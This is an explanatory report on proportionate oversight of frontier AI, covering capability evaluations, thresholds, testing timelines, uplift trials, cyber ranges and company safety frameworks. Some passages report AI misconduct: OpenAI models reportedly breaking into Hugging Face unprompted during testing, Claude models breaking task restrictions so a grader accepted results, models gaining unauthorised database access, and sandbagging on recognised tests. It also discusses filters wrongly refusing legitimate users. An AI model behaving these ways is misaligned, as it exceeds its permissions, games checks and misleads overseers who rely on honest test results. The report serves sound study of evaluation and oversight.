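# Proportionate oversight and deployment safeguards for rapidly improving frontier AI models

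## What proportionate oversight means, and why the pace of releases makes it hard

Proportionate oversight of artificial intelligence means matching the strength of the controls on an AI model to what the model can do and how much harm could follow. It applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best ones available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. The main difficulty is that a developer can release a more capable model within weeks of the last one, while tests, safeguards and laws usually take longer to prepare.

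A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, testers might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which stronger controls are required. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, one threshold was the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A safeguard is any measure, such as a filter on requests or a rule about who gets access, that lowers the chance that a model's abilities cause harm.

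Deployment includes a company's internal use of its own models as well as public release, and harm can start with internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, contrasts AI with cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer and a test before sale makes obvious sense. An incident in July 2026 supports the point. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

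These parts form a cycle. The developer, sometimes with outside help, tests a new model and compares the results with its thresholds. If the model has reached a threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer adds the required safeguards. It then releases the model to some or all users, watches what happens, and tests again when the model changes or gains new tools. A mistake in one step affects the next, so if a test misses an ability, the developer sees no threshold crossed and adds no safeguard.

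### Where the idea came from

The practice of linking controls to measured ability took shape in autumn 2023. In September, Anthropic published the first version of its policy, which committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company credits METR with the underlying framework. On 27 October, a few days before hosting the AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of nine practices that companies were using or considering. The first is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each one, and prepares to pause if those measures are not ready.

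The government wrote that policies must be "proportionate and based on capabilities", and aimed the paper at a very small number of organisations to avoid burdening the rest of the industry. The paper offered options but mandated none of them. It advised developers to make thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It also recommended lower buffer thresholds, so that developers begin strengthening controls before a model reaches the dangerous level. But the government conceded that the science of evaluation was too young to produce a set of tests that would reliably catch every risk.

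Companies turned parts of this into promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a framework describing which severe risks it would consider intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the most extreme case, the UK government announced, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies have moved further than governments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen of them, listing capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release among their common elements.

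### What makes a control proportionate

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a control should match the size and likelihood of the harm it prevents. The idea is much older than AI. Courts in places such as Germany, Canada and the European Union use it to decide whether a state may restrict a right. They usually ask, in some form, whether the measure works, whether a lighter one would work as well, and whether the harm prevented justifies the burden.

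Suppose a developer uses a filter to block questions about engineering viruses. The filter does not work if users can get round it by rewording the request, and it achieves little if a free model elsewhere gives the same answers. Even a filter that stops every dangerous request may be more restrictive than necessary, because it will probably stop vaccine researchers too. Vetting those researchers and letting them through could give nearly the same protection while hindering their work less.

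Anthropic does something like this with its current top model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. This is less restrictive than withholding the model altogether, but legitimate users still have the burden of applying for Mythos, and those who do not qualify bear a heavier one.

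The hardest question is whether the harm prevented justifies that burden, because answering it requires estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For a rare catastrophe, there may be no past cases to base an estimate on. The Claude models Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities, but the risk from each depends on who can access it and through what safeguards. The UK government called capabilities "the key driver of risk", which is a reasonable simplification for deciding which models deserve attention, but how strong the controls should be depends on more than test scores.

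### Too late, or too much

Oversight is disproportionate if controls arrive after the ability they were meant to contain, or if they are stricter than the risk warrants, including when they stay in force after the risk has shrunk.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty of controlling a model after its release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that a model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human input, by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and its maker cannot take it back. The experiment ran offline, so it shows what the model can do but doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and the researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome. If criminals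 did the same, though, they would harm some of Firefox's more than 200 million users, most of whom have presumably never heard of GLM. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, social media and other firms that deploy it, and that they have a stake in its safety too.

Excessive control harms different people. A security engineer loses an afternoon because a filter refuses a routine request, or a small company gives up on a product because it cannot afford the paperwork. Patients may wait longer for a treatment. These losses are harder to document than a break-in, since nobody files an incident report about research that never happened, so having fewer records of them does not prove that they are small.

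Excessive caution and late safeguards do not affect the people who set controls equally. A developer loses sales if it is too cautious but bears only part of the harm that a late safeguard does to others, so it will probably tend to act too late. An official who expects blame for a disaster, but little credit for a useful product that arrives on time, has a reason to err towards caution. These are tendencies at most, since a developer also fears scandal and an official may want the industry to grow. Both errors can also occur together, as when a badly made filter lets a determined attacker through but blocks a nurse's legitimate request.

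### Releases, tests and laws on different clocks

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one number. The previous record was 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

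METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. The trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about a fifth in four weeks and roughly tenfold in a year. At the older rate, it would grow a little more than threefold in a year.

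The number of releases is a poor guide to growth in ability. Artificial Analysis put Neon just one point above Google's previous best on its index, and the more noticeable change was a lower cost per task. Fable 5.2 raised the Epoch record by five points, even though its version number looks like a minor change. If a rule required a full round of tests for every new model name, much of the effort would go to small improvements, but a rule that exempted minor versions would have missed Fable 5.2. A proportionate rule therefore needs a quick measure of how much a model has improved before anyone decides how much testing it needs.

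The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. At its autumn pace of about one model a fortnight, Google would release two more models before testers had finished with the first.

In practice, outside testers often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its launch in August 2025 and worked on it for three weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Another tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The list gives examples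 rather than an industry average, because an AI model did much of the research, with human spot checks, and many launches have no disclosed period. But it is consistent with what testers told Axios in July 2026, that they now sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that short testing periods, combined with limited access and information, can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less trustworthy.

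Legislation is slower by another order of magnitude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and helped shape a state law, SB 53, which passed that September. In November 2026 California was still settling basic matters of implementation, such as which companies the law should cover. In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the think tank BISI.

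Voluntary rules and expert reviews also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's early checkpoint for automated AI research, chosen in May 2025, was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Eighteen months later, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in public models. These horizons require success only half the time, a looser standard than Anthropic's wording suggests, but the checkpoint no longer gives much early warning. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing interim updates to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for governments, because a yearly edition could not keep up.

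### The evidence dilemma

Governments must therefore choose between acting early, on thin evidence, and waiting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a premature response risks "entrenching ineffective policies", while delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 California report had already used the phrase for governing systems without a large body of scientific evidence, according to Mondaq's *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report contains a version close to Carnegie's, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

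The case for acting early has become stronger. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed. There is also some case for waiting. If a legislature had written Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint into law in 2025, the statute would now treat something leading public models can already do as a warning sign, and amending it would take another bill.

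Proportionate oversight depends heavily on how easily a decision can be reversed. A company can loosen an overcautious filter in a day, so the filter is unlikely to become entrenched and adding it early does relatively little harm. Statutes are hard to repeal. Releasing an open-weight model is even harder to reverse, which is a reason to require more evidence of safety than for a release the developer can withdraw.

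Waiting helps only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime and can share it. Anthropic gave outside researchers unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers inside and outside the company remained unsure how to interpret it. More evidence of this kind would ease the dilemma but might not resolve it.

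SB 53 is an attempt to act early without fixing the details. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain powers to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard this as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. That seems reasonable, since duties to test and report should stay useful longer than any particular threshold, but the checking is weak. Companies still choose the practices and have reasons to act late. According to Mondaq, the California report itself described much of the industry's transparency as performative. Outside testers have mostly worked by invitation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

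## Testing what a new model can do

In a capability evaluation, evaluators identify a harm they fear and then judge whether a model makes it easier to cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes current practice among the major AI developers in the Forum.

Testers first choose a threat and work out, usually with specialists, how it might unfold. For example, someone with little training might use a model to make a dangerous virus. The specialists look for a bottleneck, a step at which most people fail. They might choose laboratory troubleshooting, since experiments often fail for reasons no textbook covers. The testers then write tasks that require this skill, get the best performance they can out of the model, and compare it with a baseline, such as the score of human experts or of an earlier model. Finally, they decide what the result implies about the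 threat.

A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong. If the specialists choose the wrong bottleneck, a model could fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, whereas an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at working out details.

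Sometimes a comparison with an earlier model is enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests and safeguards for that model, relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Many small, acceptable steps can also add up to a large one, which Anthropic has called a "frog-boiling effect".

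### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full ability during testing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on questions about viruses even if it has the knowledge to answer them, so developers often test a version that rarely refuses. They give it tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold, software that lets a model work through a long task in stages. They may also try different prompts, allow more computing time or train the model further on similar tasks.

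How much effort testers should make depends on who the attacker might be. A state could spend millions on getting more out of a stolen model, while a lone amateur would probably use whatever prompts are circulating online. If testers do less than a realistic attacker would, they will underestimate the risk, and if they do far more, their results may lead to controls that the threat doesn't warrant. According to METR, OpenAI treats any one-off result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

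Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code. Anthropic reported that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than double its result in the standard setup. The company had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work.

Repeatedly prompting a model to improve its result can also inflate its score. Anthropic found that a scaffold that kept prompting recent Claude models to look for further gains often led them to break the restrictions on two restricted versions of the same task. The automatic grader accepted many of the results anyway, and the company stopped trusting those two versions.

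### Ruling a capability out

One convincing success is enough to show that a model has a capability. To rule a capability out, testers have to argue that the model would still fail with better tools, more attempts and a more skilful user.

Some tests use one cutoff to rule out a dangerous capability and another to flag it. On a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling out that a model had reached its lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. It took a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold, and did further testing if the score fell in between. Opus 4.6's best score in five attempts was 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

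A failed test does not always show that a model lacks the skill being tested. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and the model could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the equipment, so AISI warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks. By May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

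A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can often try more than ten times.

Developers therefore prefer to use easy tasks to rule out a capability, since a model that cannot do the simple parts of a job cannot do the whole job. This works well for weak models, but once a model can do the simple parts, testers know only that it might be able to do the rest.

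Within two releases, most of Anthropic's automated tests for whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher stopped being useful for that purpose. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where Anthropic would have treated a score below 0.6 as ruling the capability out. It also passed the thresholds on most of a second set. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

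The survey was much weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's summary, none of the 16 respondents believed that three months of improvements to the surrounding tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher. But the detailed results show that five had answered that this was likely or already possible, presumably before the company asked them follow-up questions. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it published the kind of risk report that its policy required for a model above the threshold.

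### Question sets

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems that come up in a virology laboratory. It has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the hardest format, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

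Human experts average 22.1% on the test. Anthropic reported 48.3% for Opus 4.6, 47.7% for Opus 4.5 and 39.7% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. With 279 questions, chance alone could move each score by about six percentage points either way, so the difference between the two Opus models could be due to chance, but both clearly outscored the experts.

Anyone can repeat a test like this in a day, and several developers use the same one, which makes comparison easier. But small differences in procedure matter. Testers who leave out the questions with images have only 107 left, and their results cannot be compared with scores on the full set.

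Fixing an experiment also takes manual skill, equipment and patience, as well as knowledge. If a model scores higher than the experts, a lack of this knowledge may no longer stop a novice who has the model, but the novice could still fail for lack of the other three.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build to be attacked. AISI's range The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

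*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so that a model gets credit for partial progress. This is useful because a small gain in reliability could turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that often does. A model with a 95% chance of getting through each step would finish all 32 only about a fifth of the time, but at 98% it would finish just over half the time.

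In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. That summer AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The best of them finished seven times out of ten.

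These results are more informative than a quiz about hacking because the model has to carry out the attack. But the range has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders made sure there was a route to the database. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls the range the best available public proxy for this kind of ability, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Finishing it is good evidence of danger to small, badly defended companies, but much weaker evidence of danger to a well-run bank.

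### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers give one group the model and a control group only the internet. Both groups do the same task, and the researchers compare their scores. Such trials are slow, expensive and fairly rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers.

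In one of Anthropic's trials, people with doctorates had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Before testing Opus 4.5, the company named two results that it would treat as an important signal. One was an uplift of more than 2, meaning that the group with the model got more than double the control group's score. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in that group. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the model reached neither threshold.

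The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean anything here. The Opus 4.5 group had an average score of 0.668, which implies about 0.339 for its control group. An average of 0.678, only 0.01 higher, would have brought the uplift to 2. When Anthropic reported on the next model, it gave the Opus 4.5 average as 0.61, about 0.06 lower than before.

Small groups add a lot more uncertainty. Another Anthropic trial, about acquiring biological weapons, had only eight to ten people in each group. Suppose the virology trial had ten people per group and their scores typically differed from the average by 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for an uplift of 1.97 would run from about 1.3 to 3.0, so the model's true uplift might be modest or well past the signal. To distinguish 1.97 from 2 with the same spread of scores, Anthropic would need more than 7,000 people in each group.

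The next result went down. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is the newer model.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results rise and fall exactly with the time participants were given, so the dip may have little to do with the models. Differences between the participants could also explain it. It helps to compare each group with its own control group, which had the same amount of time, but the small number of participants still leaves uncertainty.

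Anthropic also made its signal harder to reach by lowering the limit from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, arguing that this better reflects the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, which was above both limits. But changing a limit as models approach it weakens the main benefit of setting one in advance, even if the reason is good.

A small trial may still detect a large effect. Anthropic had 20 molecular biologists produce plans for new biological workflows, and those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. There was no statistically significant difference in scores between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a trial of that size had little chance of detecting a difference between two successive models.

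The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests more times, but trials with biologists are much more expensive and harder to extend than tests run in software. For software tests, AISI has released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. Developers could at least publish a confidence interval with every uplift figure and avoid treating a result just short of a threshold as reassurance.

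### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so high that the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

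ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous abilities, but scores are also rising on tests that do. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. In the Kimi K3 assessment, published in July, the most capable models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

A test can stop being useful for ruling out a capability long before it saturates. The virology questions still separate Sonnet 4.5 from the Opus models, but all three score so far above the experts that the test can't rule out the capability in any of them.

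Testers can keep an old test useful by limiting the resources a model can use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for each task in its main set of cyber tests. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and models' results were still improving with more tokens at that limit.

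The alternative is to build harder tests, and AISI is adding active defenders to its ranges. Harder tasks are usually longer, though, so they cost more to run and need more expert time to set a human baseline. Only six tasks in AISI's main set take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few timings of people doing them. Good tests are taking longer, while developers are giving outside testers less time with each model.

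### The same model in a different setup

Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 only with a special test setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The difference comes largely from memory. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with that setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix, which was to keep the reasoning between moves and summarise older material when it grew too long. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

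ARC Prize now publishes results both for its standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and for a setup with OpenAI's own memory features. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. Its best result with those features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best result on the standard setup.

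The score from a standard setup is better for comparing companies or following a trend over the years. For safety, the higher score is usually more relevant, because customers and attackers will use whatever setup works best. A developer that reported only the standard result for a dangerous ability could make its model look much safer than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Sandbagging is a bigger problem for ruling out a capability than for showing that one is present, since a model can hack into a simulated network only if it has the ability to do so.

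Testers have no method that reliably catches a model sandbagging, or hiding what it can do. They look for inconsistencies, such as a model that solves a hard problem but fails an easier one of the same kind, and they check its written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. They can also train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it hasn't shown. The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating surprisingly low scores as well as surprisingly high ones. It wrote that models did not yet seem to sandbag on their own initiative to a significant degree, though that judgement, like any other test result, could go out of date.

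### When to test, and when to test again

When to run a test depends on how the harm could happen. A novice cannot misuse a model before getting access to it, so tests for novice misuse can wait until shortly before release. Tests for whether a model might act against its developer's wishes, or be useful to a foreign government that stole it, need to happen during training and before staff start using the model for their own work.

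Full tests throughout training would be impractical, so some developers run quick automated tests and look for unexpected jumps in the results. They may also track how well the model predicts text in a subject such as biology. These checks take days at most. A closer look at a specific bottleneck takes a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and longer if the testers find something worrying.

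Companies have chosen different triggers for retesting, according to the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison. Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment of any model notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. OpenAI's triggers included changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further. Google DeepMind's trigger was a "material increase in performance", which leaves more to judgement.

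Fixed testing intervals are easy for outsiders to check, but the amount of progress between tests varies. In six months, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 80% at METR's original growth rate and more than triples at its latest rate. Triggers based on performance adapt better, as long as someone runs the quick tests needed to notice a change.

A trigger that depends on the release of a new model can miss improvements to an existing one. In AISI's tests, successful attempts on The Last Ones rose from three in ten to six in ten with a newer version of Mythos Preview. That difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

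### Leaving a margin for growth

A safety margin, such as the buffer thresholds that the UK government recommended in 2023, allows for the progress models make between tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could emerge unexpectedly. They scored the published policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%.

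The size of a margin depends on how fast models improve, how long the developer goes between tests, how long it needs to prepare its safeguards, and how much ability the testers may have missed. The following illustration doesn't come from any company's policy.

Suppose a developer wants stronger controls in place before its models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. It tests every three months and needs another month to install the controls, so it has to allow for four months of growth. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, in four months. The developer also allows for a doubling from better scaffolds, roughly what Anthropic found in its coding test. Together, these give a factor of about 3.6, and 40 divided by 3.6 is about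 11. The developer should therefore start installing the controls when a test shows that a model can reliably complete 11-hour tasks.

The trigger is sensitive to the growth rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling every eight months, which would have put the trigger at about 14 hours. If a model scored just under that and growth then continued at the faster rate, four months later the developer's models, with better scaffolds, could be completing 51-hour tasks without the controls.

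A margin can also be too wide. If the doubling time were really eight months and the models had no hidden ability, those at the 11-hour mark would take nearly 15 months to reach 40 hours. Until then, users would have to put up with controls that weren't yet needed. Testing every month would shorten this period, because the margin would have to cover only two months of growth and the trigger could rise to about 15 hours.

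Frequent testing helps only if the tests are hard enough to measure a new model's abilities. The longest task in AISI's main set takes an expert 12 hours, so testers using that set could barely detect when a model reached an 11-hour trigger, and could not distinguish a model that can do 20-hour tasks from one that can do 40-hour tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have also exceeded both of AISI's growth estimates, and the institute does not yet know whether they mark a new trend.

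## Capability thresholds and what crossing one requires

Large AI developers use safety frameworks to set out in advance how they will respond once testers have judged how capable a model is. These frameworks consist mostly of if-then rules. Each rule specifies an ability and the controls that a model with this ability needs. It should also specify what the company does if a model has the ability but the controls aren't ready.

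OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

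OpenAI chooses in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but a score doesn't trigger these rules by itself. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for slower tests such as laboratory studies. If the group decides that the model has crossed it, a further report covers the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, with oversight from a board committee.

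Leaving room for judgement prevents one flawed test from delaying the release of a harmless model. But everyone who applies the rule works for, or helps to run, the company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI also restricts thresholds to dangers that meet certain criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm that testers can measure, the harm must not be achievable with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI removed political persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through other policies.

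### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July 2026. OpenAI's framework is older, but in May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and their wording below comes from version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. Google has since added lower "tracked" levels, meant to give earlier warning.

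| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | No separate threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
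| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Higher: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
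| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Has sped up AI progress substantially, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost |

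The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, which for both Anthropic and OpenAI concerns someone with basic training who could not make a weapon alone. Their higher thresholds differ. Anthropic's concerns a team that has millions of dollars and several recent PhDs and lacks only a leading specialist, of whom there are a few hundred, while OpenAI's concerns a single expert.

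For automated research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold increase. The two companies measure progress differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but models would probably reach Anthropic's threshold before OpenAI's Critical threshold. They should reach OpenAI's High threshold before either, though crossing it requires only stronger security.

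Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks, even though it puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2. A company can add controls that its framework does not call for, but outsiders then can't learn from the policy what level of ability led to them, or what would have to change before the company relaxed them.

The UK government advises that different observers should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Thresholds that rely on words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" fall short of this. More precise wording has its own problems. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling how much researchers get done. It revised the threshold again in July and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

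### Ability and added harm

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. Google's thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks also depend on how much harm the model would add, so a model can cross the first kind of threshold without crossing the second.

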